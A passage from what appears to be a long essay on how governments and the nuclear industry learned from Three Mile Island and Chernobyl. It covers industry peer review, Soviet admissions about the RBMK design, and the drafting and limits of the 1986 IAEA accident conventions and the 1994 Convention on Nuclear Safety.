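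Companies had another financial reason to care about the safety of one another's plants. Under a federal liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute if one owner's accident costs more than its private insurance covers. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made owners realise they were in effect insuring one another. That may explain why competitors accepted intrusive inspections from one another so soon.

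INPO's figures suggest that plant performance improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it would have made at constant full power, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median was above 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. But these figures do not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO's work rather than the NRC's new rules, better equipment or commercial pressure to keep plants running.

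The arrangement includes secrecy because managers will probably speak more openly if their admissions stay private. But the GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC had also cut back one type of management inspection because INPO was doing similar work, although by 1991 the auditors had found no sign that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections.

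### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, but most of the collapse in orders came before the accident. Utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Electricity demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then at less than half that rate, so utilities no longer needed the plants they had planned. High interest rates hurt projects that took a decade to build. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff estimated that the real cost of building a unit of nuclear capacity more than doubled between 1971 and 1978.

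The accident made matters worse, mainly for plants under construction, whose owners had to change designs and wait longer for licences. It also gave opponents a strong argument and investors a reason to fear losing a plant overnight. The commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more even if Unit 2 could run again, which it never did. Utilities still finished many of the plants under construction, and the number of operating reactors in the country rose from 72 in October 1979 to 112 in 1990. Without the accident, utilities would probably have completed more of the plants they had begun, but slow demand and high costs would still have kept new orders scarce for years.

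### Why no treaty followed

Foreign governments paid close attention to the accident, but they mostly looked for lessons about their own plants. France and the Netherlands sent observers, the State Department passed NRC reports on to many countries, and Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980. Soviet officials blamed the accident on capitalism.

Other states had little reason to seek a treaty. The release was tiny, and the plant stands more than 300 kilometres from the nearest foreign territory. In terms of the condition set out earlier, other states might have raised q, their estimate of the chance of an American accident, but M, their own share of the damage, still looked close to zero. A similar accident in a small, densely populated European country might have immediately raised the question of warning neighbours, even if it released no more radiation.

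Congress and the NRC also had authority over almost everything the commission had criticised. They could require new training, redesigned control rooms and evacuation plans without another government's agreement. These reforms were likely to lower the risk directly, so a treaty would have added little protection for Americans. The commission recommended an international network for sharing operating experience, but intended the industry to run it without a treaty between states.

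Within the United States, the liability law spread the cost of one company's accident across all the others, and the companies accepted outside inspection through INPO within months. No comparable arrangement made one government pay for another's accident, which may explain the absence of a treaty better than a lack of humility does.

International cooperation was therefore voluntary. The IAEA reviewed its safety standards, which remained advisory, and in 1984 and 1985 it issued its guidelines on assistance and reporting. In 1982 it created Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs). When a government asks for a review, the IAEA assembles experts from other countries, who spend about three weeks at a plant watching the staff work and comparing what they see with international standards. They make recommendations, which the IAEA has no power to enforce.

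The first team went to South Korea in 1983. The United States did not host one until 1987, after Chernobyl, although it had its own peer inspections by then. A government that volunteers for a review must have some doubt about its plants, or at least some use for outside approval. The programme is least able to correct the most overconfident governments, because a government that feels certain its plants are safe need never invite a team.

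### How long the humility lasted

In CBS News polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in April 1979. Support recovered slowly and unevenly, falling again after Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 2025 Gallup found that 61 per cent favoured nuclear energy. The two pollsters asked different questions, and neither measured what officials believed, so the figures are at best a rough guide to the government's confidence.

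Evidence from the plants is more worrying. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had gone unheeded in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. INPO blamed the plant's weak safety culture and called the discovery a defining moment for the industry. Nobody was hurt, but the reformed NRC had regulated the plant and INPO had inspected it for more than two decades, and neither had prevented the damage.

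Renewed confidence may be justified. American reactors have run for well over 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melt. In the earlier illustrative calculation, 4,000 reactor-years without a core melt would raise belief in the low accident rate from 36 to about 96 per cent. But these reactors operated under the rules adopted after the accident, so their record cannot show that looser rules would have worked as well.

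That distinction matters for the plan to restart Three Mile Island's Unit 1, which did not melt down but which the NRC kept shut until 1985. It then ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. The current owner, Constellation Energy, has renamed the site the Christopher Crane Clean Energy Center and agreed in 2024 to sell the plant's electricity to Microsoft for 20 years. In July 2026, federal regulators said the plant was on track to produce power by mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026). In September, the NRC and the Department of Energy found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

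Three Mile Island is one of three closed plants that American companies are trying to revive, partly to supply data centres. According to The Express' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began to decommission it. The long record of safe operation is therefore only indirect evidence about the safety of a restart. Trade journalist Aaron Larson's *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (2026) treats the three projects as a lesson in regulatory speed. But a public meeting in July about the restart revived old fears among some neighbours, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Former Three Mile Island nuclear plant restart continues checking boxes* (2026).

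A government can learn from an accident and still want nuclear power, so the restart alone doesn't prove that Americans have forgotten the 1979 accident. A better test is whether the NRC would delay the project over an unresolved safety question while customers wait for the electricity. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission found that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

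## Chernobyl: how the Soviet leadership came to admit failure

The Soviet Union had seven years to learn from Three Mile Island before one of its own reactors exploded. According to *The Soviet Nuclear Power Industry* (1981), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the Soviet press blamed the American accident on irresponsible, profit-seeking private companies and assumed that Soviet planners would take better care of the public. Andranik Petrosyants, who ran the state committee on atomic energy, had written in 1971 that nuclear plants were no more dangerous than other industrial plants and could be built in large cities.

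The lessons the Soviet Union missed had little to do with capitalism. In the foreword to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the agency's director general wrote that the country had not acted on lessons about operating experience, training and control-room design.

Soviet engineers did take some precautions. In July 1979 the chairman of the NRC, who had met the head of the Soviet electricity ministry, wrote that the Soviet Union had more or less settled on a pressurised-water reactor with a full American-style concrete containment. But the country also kept building the RBMK, a Soviet design with only partial containment. The RBMK needed no giant steel pressure vessel, so ordinary factories could make its parts. Planners had intended pressurised-water reactors for Chernobyl, according to the economist Robert Campbell's *Soviet Energy Technologies* (1980), but the station got RBMKs.

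Official figures for the risk varied widely. In 1983 the news agency Novosti put the probability of an accident that released radioactivity at one in a million, according to David Marples's *Chernobyl and Nuclear Power in the USSR* (1986). A Soviet article about the town built for Chernobyl's workers, which the website Seventeen Moments in Soviet History reprints as *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*, put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. If that figure was for a single reactor, it was twice the American estimate in WASH-1400. The two Soviet figures are hard to reconcile for an RBMK, which had little to hold back radioactive material after a meltdown.

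A few people expressed doubts in print. In 1979 the engineer Nikolai Dollezhal and the economist Yuri Koryakin published an article in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. They argued that nuclear plants were using up land and water in the crowded European part of the country, and that moving nuclear fuel by rail would become riskier as the industry grew. They wanted future plants built in huge complexes in remote areas. The Soviet press later rejected their main argument without naming them. According to Marples's summary, the article did not question the RBMK reactor, whose design Dollezhal had led.

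In *Leaking the Nuclear News* (1986), the journalist Bohdan Nahaylo describes readers' letters that the newspaper *Trud* printed in 1982, including one from a welder who asked who could guarantee that a Three Mile Island would not happen in the Soviet Union. A month before the explosion, a Ukrainian newspaper reported defective materials and a demoralised workforce at the Chernobyl construction site. The KGB had already reported shortcomings in the plant's construction to the party's Central Committee in February 1979, according to a University of Maryland Digital Archive list of secret papers.

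### Design flaws and earlier warnings

Two features of the RBMK made it dangerous. Its graphite slows neutrons, which sustains the chain reaction, while its water carries away heat and absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and produces more heat and steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The effect grew stronger as the fuel aged and when few control rods were in the core.

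The second flaw was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction. Each had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by increasing the power. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

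Accidents and tests had revealed both problems. In 1975 an accident damaged an RBMK near Leningrad and, in retrospect, showed that a local surge in the reaction could harm the core. The staff at Chernobyl never learned its cause. Chernobyl's Unit 1 suffered a fuel failure in 1982, which the energy ministry investigated poorly. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the effect of the control rods.

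Secrecy, the usual explanation for these missed warnings, fits the Leningrad accident better than it fits Ignalina. The RBMK's chief design engineer told the other plants about the Ignalina discovery and promised to correct the rods, but he never did, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the rods would be dangerous could never occur. Unlike the Davis-Besse warning, which did not reach the operators who needed it, this one reached the right organisations and they forgot it, so more openness would not have been enough to fix the problem.

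### The test on 26 April 1986

Before shutting down Unit 4 for maintenance, the staff planned to test whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply had stopped could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started.

The reactor first ran at half power for about 11 hours. When the operators reduced it further, the power dropped to 30 megawatts of heat, and they could raise it only to 200. The test plan required at least 700, but they decided to go ahead. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction, had built up in the core, so they had to withdraw most of the control rods to keep the reactor running. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but only six to eight remained. The operators thought this rule was meant to help keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that having so few rods in the core also made the steam effect much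 stronger. The computer also took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number of rods.

At 1:23:04 a.m. the steam supply to the turbine closed. Four of the eight pumps began to slow, and more of the water boiled. An operator triggered the emergency shutdown 36 seconds later, and within seconds the reactor exploded. The core's enclosure could withstand the steam from about two burst fuel channels. When more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and tore the remaining channels apart. The IAEA's advisers could not be certain what started the power surge, but they thought the descending control rods had probably been decisive.

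### From silence to a televised address

The leaders in Moscow later misinformed others, but at first they were misinformed themselves. The first official report to reach the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, wrongly stated that the core was being cooled and that nobody needed to leave the nearby town of Pripyat, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents. The authorities evacuated the town on the afternoon of 27 April, but told the rest of the country nothing.

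On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant on Sweden's east coast. The Swedes soon established that the plant was not leaking and that the radioactivity had come from the Soviet Union. That evening Soviet television broadcast a notice of a few sentences, saying that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. According to Savranskaya (2020), the CIA also learned of the accident that day, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet notice. Gorbachev later asked his officials why the Soviet leadership had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes.

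The next day, according to minutes published by the National Security Archive, the Politburo's new Chernobyl group approved three different texts: one for the press, one for the leaders of some capitalist countries and one for the leaders of some socialist countries. By then the Politburo knew this was the worst accident in the industry's history. Notes from its 29 April session record fears that molten fuel might reach the water under the reactor and cause another explosion.

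Secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. Soviet officials announced that two people had died, and American intelligence analysts called the figure "preposterous", although it was correct for the first day.

By 12 May, 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment. Hospitals then began discharging them in large numbers. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament who copied the group's secret minutes in 1991, connects the discharges to an entry for 8 May, which records that the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation dose tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. The higher limits made the official picture look better without making anyone safer, although some of the discharges may have been justified, since only 345 of the 10,198 had symptoms of radiation sickness.

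Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident in a televised address on 14 May, 18 days after the explosion. He accused the West of using the accident to slander the Soviet Union, extended a pause in Soviet nuclear tests and called for closer international cooperation on nuclear accidents. He did not yet fully explain the cause.

### What the Politburo heard on 3 July

Ten weeks after the explosion, the Politburo met to discuss the findings of a government commission led by Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev took notes, available in translation as *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986). The National Security Archive has also published parts of the official record as *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*.

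Shcherbina ranked the operators' mistakes as the main cause. But he told the Politburo that flaws in the reactor had turned those mistakes into the largest accident in the industry's history. He said the steam effect was twice as strong as the designers had calculated, and that the control rods could make it worse as they began to enter the core. He also said a mistaken belief in absolute safety had become "a dangerous conviction". The Kemeny Commission had used nearly the same words about the American industry seven years earlier.

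Others went further. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov said if the accident had not happened at Chernobyl, it would have happened somewhere else. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, said they had "created a legend" about the safety of nuclear plants. Gennady Shasharin, a deputy energy minister, admitted he had known that the reactor was unreliable, and added that nobody would find this in the papers. These admissions, like American officials' testimony after Three Mile Island, are good evidence that confidence had fallen. The Soviet officials made them in secret, with no foreign audience to impress.

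The officials closest to the reactor's design conceded the least. Efim Slavsky headed the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secretive body responsible for the design. He called the RBMK a good reactor and blamed the accident on a pointless experiment. His deputy, Alexander Meshkov, insisted that the reactor was safe if the staff followed the rules. Gorbachev replied that Meshkov was blaming everyone else.

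Gorbachev mostly blamed people who ranked above the plant's operators but below the Politburo. He complained that scientists and ministers had always assured the leadership that everything was under control, and that they had silenced Dollezhal. In his view, the nuclear ministries had escaped the party's supervision, and the Central Committee could have prevented the accident if it had received correct information in time. As Savranskaya points out, he attacked the decision to build plants near cities as if the party leadership had not approved it. This explanation let him keep his faith in the party after losing faith in the nuclear industry, and even conclude that the party needed more control.

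Following the same diagnosis, the commission proposed banning new RBMK stations, apart from six reactors already under construction, and creating a separate ministry for nuclear power. Engineers were already fitting extra neutron absorbers and changing the fuel to weaken the steam effect. Gorbachev said these reactors should be banned, but he dismissed Shasharin's proposal to shut some of them down as "not serious". The country continued with nuclear power. According to a CIA assessment in Savranskaya's collection, the accident eliminated only four or five of the 35 reactors the Soviet Union planned to build between 1986 and 1990, because most were of a newer type.

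The Politburo also had to decide what to tell foreigners. The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, pointed out that foreign experts had already modelled the accident, and asked whether the Soviet Union should "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev wanted to tell the agency and the world everything that was not specifically military. He said the Soviet Union owed this to humanity, but he also argued that secrecy would hurt the country because the West already knew the facts. He then asked colleagues not to hurry to publish anything about the meeting itself.

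### The Vienna account and its revision

The public explanation that summer focused on the staff. On 21 July a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, headlined its story *'Gross breaches' caused accident*. Soviet scientists led by the chemist Valery Legasov conceded more in a detailed account they presented to international experts at an IAEA meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. Specialists who had read the account in advance told the Los Angeles Times that it put human error first but acknowledged that the design had made the reactor hard to manage.

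The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, based its first report, INSAG-1, largely on this account. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to construct others. Its revised report of 1992, INSAG-7, drew on two later Soviet inquiries and gave more weight to the reactor's design and to poor "safety culture". INSAG had coined that term after the accident for the priority that people and organisations give to safety.

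| Cause | Politburo, July 1986 | Vienna, August 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Main cause | Given almost all the blame | Seriously at fault, but broke fewer rules than first reported |
| Steam effect | Main design flaw | Disclosed | Basic reason for the instability |
| Control rods | Could worsen a surge | Flaw not disclosed | Probably decisive |
| Ministries and regulators | Severely criticised | Little discussed | Poor safety culture throughout |

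Several of the operators' supposed violations turned out to have been allowed. No rule in 1986 forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorised the staff to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and normal procedures required them to disable one of the automatic shutdowns at low power. INSAG-1 had stated that this shutdown would have saved the reactor. But the shutdown would have inserted the same faulty control rods, and INSAG-7 concluded that it might have destroyed the reactor earlier.

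INSAG still faulted the operators for leaving too few rods in the core and for changing the test plan on the spot when the reactor was already in an abnormal state. Anatoly Dyatlov, who ran the test and later went to prison for it, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised report contained errors, including its claim that water had begun to boil at the very bottom of the core. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but INSAG also warned that new information might change the explanation again.

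The Politburo had heard about the flaw in the control rods seven weeks before Soviet scientists left it out of their account in Vienna. INSAG wrote that its first report would have been different if it had known about the flaw. Some Western analysts who tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet data found that the steam effect alone could not easily account for such a rapid surge, and they suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987.

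These dates suggest that Soviet officials admitted facts mainly when foreigners had discovered them or were about to. The notice of 28 April followed the Swedish alarm, and the admission about the rods followed the Western calculations. The commission's experts had also warned that an international inspection would condemn the RBMK. But fear of exposure can't explain everything, since Soviet scientists supplied the data that led others to the flaw in the rods. INSAG-7 does not explain why these scientists left out the flaw itself. They may have concealed it, or may still have thought it unimportant, as many engineers had since 1983.

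### Gorbachev, openness and nuclear weapons

Some of Gorbachev's remarks suggest the accident changed his view of much more than reactors. At one Politburo session he said one or two more such accidents would be worse for the country than total nuclear war. On 3 July he compared Chernobyl to the use of a weapon of mass destruction. Twenty years later he called the accident a "historic turning point" and said it had allowed so much more freedom of expression that the Soviet system could no longer continue as it was.

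But Gorbachev had begun to move in this direction before the accident. He proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons in January 1986 and, according to the Belarusian journalist Hushtyn (2021), announced glasnost, his policy of openness, in February. In February 1985, a month before he took power, the Soviet Union had agreed to let the IAEA inspect some civilian nuclear sites, although the inspectors saw only a model power station and a small research facility.

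We can't tell from Gorbachev's remarks about nuclear war whether Chernobyl converted him to disarmament or gave him a powerful argument for a view he already held. He would probably have said much the same in either case. His recollection twenty years later is even weaker evidence, because by then he knew how events had turned out.

A better test is whether Gorbachev's doubts spread to the Soviet armed forces, which operated far more dangerous equipment than the electricity industry. At the July meeting the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, reported that an inspection had found radiation problems on submarines and poorly stored nuclear warheads. Chernyaev's notes record no decision about either problem, though Gorbachev might have dealt with them elsewhere, and he later exempted military matters from his call for openness. On this evidence, the accident clearly destroyed his trust in the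 nuclear ministries and probably strengthened his existing commitment to arms control.

The accident may have done more for openness by angering the public than by humbling the leadership. In October 1986 a group of cleanup workers wrote to the newspaper *Pravda* about poor medical care and broken promises, and the Central Committee conceded that officials had treated them heartlessly. By 1989 other cleanup workers were trying to set up an independent national organisation. The historian Serhii Plokhy links the disaster to the Ukrainian independence movement and the end of the Soviet Union. Gorbachev's government did not always welcome this pressure. In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that officials were obstructing the publication of a nuclear engineer's account of Chernobyl. He argued that foreigners should not know more about the disaster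 than Soviet citizens did.

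## How the 1986 nuclear accident conventions were made and what they require

On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, the member states of the IAEA adopted two treaties. One requires states to warn other countries about certain nuclear accidents, and the other governs how states ask for and give help. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, calls this a speed record for agreements between governments. The states could act this fast because much of the wording already existed and the drafters left out what the nuclear powers would not accept.

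### Guidelines that nobody had to follow

Some governments had wanted such rules for years. Delegates' statements in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) mention that Austria complained in 1979 that the agency neglected the effects of nuclear plants across borders, and that the United States made a proposal in 1981. When the IAEA surveyed 56 countries in 1982, 44 said they might be unable to cope with a major radiation accident alone. But too few governments were ready for a treaty, so the IAEA asked experts to write guidelines that neighbouring countries could use in their own agreements.

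Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), the country receiving help would direct the work on its own territory, normally pay the helpers' costs and protect them from lawsuits. Using the guidelines did not oblige a country to offer or accept help.

A year later, the IAEA issued its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which dealt with warnings. Soviet and American experts took part in the meeting that produced them. The guidelines defined an accident as reportable if radioactive material had crossed, or might cross, an international boundary and "could be of radiological safety significance". The treaty's drafters copied this definition almost word for word.

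The 1985 guidelines also contained a more practical rule, which officials could follow without judging how dangerous a release was. Nuclear plants are surrounded by emergency planning zones, where authorities prepare to protect the public. If a plant's zone extended into a neighbouring country, that country should be told at once whenever the plant alerted outside authorities. The rule covered only plants near a border, so it would not have helped Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. The 1986 drafters could have extended it to more distant countries, but they dropped it. At their last meeting, Argentina's expert complained that the new treaty did not reflect all the guidelines' recommendations on reportable events and joint planning.

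### Four weeks in Vienna

Early in May 1986 Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who headed the IAEA, flew to Moscow with two senior colleagues. According to Fischer, Blix was the first person from outside the Soviet Union to inspect the Chernobyl site, which he saw from the air. Blix later told the United Nations General Assembly that they had discussed how every country could learn from the accident and what safety measures governments should consider.

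Australia proposed negotiating both agreements, and West Germany called for special sessions of the IAEA's Board of Governors and General Conference. In his televised address on 14 May, Gorbachev suggested an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power. A week later, the Board decided to convene experts to draft the treaties.

Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, chaired by the Dutch diplomat van Gorkom. They started from drafts by the IAEA's staff. Their hardest question was whether the duty to warn should cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted a "full-scope" treaty covering every nuclear accident, but two nuclear powers, one of them the United States, resisted.

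The American expert cited national security and argued that weapons accidents posed too small a hazard to need detailed rules. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and could safely accept the duty. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons.

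The chairman then found a compromise, a one-sentence article under which states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China announced that they would voluntarily report accidents involving weapons. France had favoured a full-scope treaty but maintained that a state could withhold information that might endanger its national security. Japan's expert hoped that governments would treat the new article as a legal obligation, although its wording does not create one.

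### What a state must report

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, and sites that handle radioactive waste. It also covers the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive sources used in medicine, industry, farming and research, and those that power spacecraft. The treaty makes no exception for military reactors, so it can apply to a failure on a nuclear submarine. Australia's expert thought it unique for states to accept such legal duties for both civil and military facilities.

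The duty arises when an accident at one of these facilities releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be physically affected, stating what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where.

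The government must then promptly send whatever information it has on the cause and likely course of the accident, the amount, composition and height of the release, the weather forecast, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public. It must also answer questions from affected countries as far as is reasonably practicable. The IAEA passes the first warning on to its members and to any other country at risk. Every party must keep a contact point open day and night.

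The early notification treaty came into force on 27 October 1986, thirty days after three states had agreed to be bound. The treaty database ECOLEX's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* wrongly gives the year as 1987. The assistance treaty followed on 26 February 1987. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 current parties to the notification treaty, four of them international organisations. The same agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 for the assistance treaty. Nearly every country with a working nuclear power plant has joined the notification treaty. North Korea sent experts to Vienna in 1986 but is not listed as a party.

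### Who decides that an accident is serious

Several delegations saw the main weakness at once. Italy's expert pointed out that the country where the accident happened would judge whether its effects might cross a border and whether they would matter on the other side, and he refused to join the consensus on this article. Switzerland's expert warned that countries would interpret "radiological safety significance" very differently, as European governments had just done with international radiation limits after Chernobyl. Canada and Portugal also wanted a clearer definition of the term.

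Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a simpler test, under which a state would also have to notify others whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own people. Such measures are hard to hide, and the test doesn't require anyone to predict what will happen abroad. The Dutch expert accepted the final text on the understanding that an accident of this kind would always require notification, but the treaty does not contain that rule.

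Applying the two tests to the accidents in earlier sections shows how much the wording matters.

| Event | Treaty wording | Austrian, Italian and Swiss proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | No duty | No duty |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Arguable | Duty once the governor advised people to leave |
| Discovery of the control-rod flaw at Ignalina, 1983 | No duty | No duty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Duty once a significant release abroad seemed possible | Duty by 27 April, when the authorities evacuated Pripyat |

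At Three Mile Island, the US government could have argued that it had no duty to notify other countries because the release was tiny, or that it did because some officials feared an explosion. At Chernobyl, the proposed test would have required the Soviet government to report the accident most of a day before the alarms went off in Sweden. Under the treaty's wording, however, officials who believed the falsely reassuring first report to the Politburo might have argued that they did not yet expect any danger abroad.

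The treaty also sets no penalty for staying silent. Parties that disagree must consult each other, and after a year either can take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But a state may opt out of both when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to the entry for the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Even if a state accepts the court's authority, any ruling would come long after people needed the warning.

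Neither test would have produced a report from Davis-Besse or Ignalina, which offered the most useful warnings. *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended amending the treaty to cover incidents as well as accidents. States have instead shared such information voluntarily. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of industrialised countries, began a trial of an incident reporting system in 1980, and the IAEA opened it to its own members in 1983. By April 1997 the system held 2,522 reports, which national authorities had selected. Fischer writes that earlier attempts had met resistance, apparently because such reports might reveal confidential information, and they could also make a manufacturer or plant look unsafe.

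### Rules for asking for help

The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) follows the 1984 guidelines closely. A country can ask any other party or the IAEA for help, whether or not the accident began on its own territory, but it must specify what it needs. A government that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and it may refuse. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could lend.

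Most of the remaining rules protect the helpers. The country receiving help gives them immunity from arrest and prosecution for their work, handles claims from people they harm and normally compensates them for their own injuries. A state may opt out of these rules when it joins. Argentina's expert objected that a country already suffering from an accident would also have to pay for its helpers' mistakes. The American expert replied, in effect, that the protections would make it easier for the United States to offer help.

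Luxembourg, which had no reactors but lay just across the border from a large nuclear plant, objected that if a foreign reactor contaminated its territory, the responsible country could send a cleanup team and then bill Luxembourg for the work. Its expert wanted whoever caused the contamination to pay. Austria also pressed for rules on liability, but the experts left that question for later.

### When states have used the treaties, and when they have not

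In 1987, Brazil made the first request under the assistance treaty, according to Fischer. That September, scavengers in Goiânia had broken open an abandoned radiotherapy source, contaminating people and homes. Because the accident did not involve a power plant or threaten another country, asking for help carried much less political risk than reporting a release drifting towards a neighbour.

The treaty was harder to apply to the ruthenium cloud of 2017. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, and no government reported an accident that could explain it. Measurements and weather patterns pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The treaty clearly covers reprocessing plants, but the concentrations in the rest of Europe were too low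 to endanger health. Even if the release came from Mayak, Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report it because the release had no "radiological safety significance" for any other country.

As with Chernobyl, other countries knew about the release because they had measured it themselves. The 1986 drafters had considered an article requiring affected countries to send such measurements to the IAEA for distribution, but left it out. They did include a provision that lets a country without nuclear activities ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a nuclear state outside the treaty.

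The seizure of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant by Russian forces in March 2022 raised a different problem. The treaty applies to a state's own facilities and to those of people or organisations under its jurisdiction or control. After an accident at the plant, Ukraine could have a duty to report as its owner, and Russia as the power controlling the people who run it. In 1986 the American expert had praised the text for avoiding this kind of divided responsibility.

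It is also unclear whether damage from shelling is an "accident". Australia's expert took the word to include sabotage and terrorist attacks, but the treaty does not define it. Parties to a later treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, discussed the war at a review meeting. According to *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, some said they were revising their emergency plans, and the parties recalled both 1986 treaties. This shows that the treaties still matter to emergency planners, but not that any state has used either one to give a warning or request help.

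### From warnings to safety standards

Neither 1986 treaty requires a country to make its reactors safer. In a draft resolution for the September conference, circulated by the IAEA, Austria asked governments to consider binding safety standards for all nuclear plants and mentioned that specialised IAEA staff might verify compliance. The conference instead agreed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities, and the IAEA continued to give advice.

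Plant operators organised sooner than governments did. In 1988 and 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to exchange information about running plants safely. Its headquarters are in London, but it held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989. Soviet operators joined the same association as the capitalist companies that the Soviet press had blamed for Three Mile Island. WANO later added peer reviews much like INPO's. The Kemeny Commission had recommended a network of this kind after Three Mile Island, but operators formed a global one only after Chernobyl.

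The IAEA's staff had argued for a treaty on reactor safety since the 1960s. In September 1991, at a conference that the European Union had proposed, the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, took up the idea, and Blix supported it. Governments agreed on a text in June 1994, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force on 24 October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl.

Under this treaty each country must have a nuclear regulator that is separate from any body promoting nuclear power, and must license and inspect its plants. It must also review the safety of its existing plants as soon as possible and urgently make any necessary improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to standard, it must close the plant as soon as practically possible. These duties are much more demanding than a promise to send a warning, but they apply only to civilian power reactors on land. Governments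 that had agreed to warn other countries about accidents on nuclear submarines did not agree to let those countries review the submarines' safety.

Under the 1994 treaty, each country submits a report at least every three years on how it has met its duties. Other parties read it, send questions and discuss the answers at a meeting. No international inspector enforces the duties. A government that ignores criticism risks embarrassment, but nobody can fine it or order it to shut a reactor. During the August 1986 talks in Vienna, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Post-Mortem* questioned whether the IAEA was ready or able to clamp down on unsafe countries, and the 1994 treaty did not give it the power to do so.

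INPO's reviewers visit the plants they judge, but reviewers under the Convention on Nuclear Safety mainly study governments' reports on themselves. An overconfident government can sincerely report that it has no serious safety problems. The review is most likely to correct that overconfidence when another country knows enough about the same type of reactor to challenge the report.

### Doubt at home or fear of the neighbours

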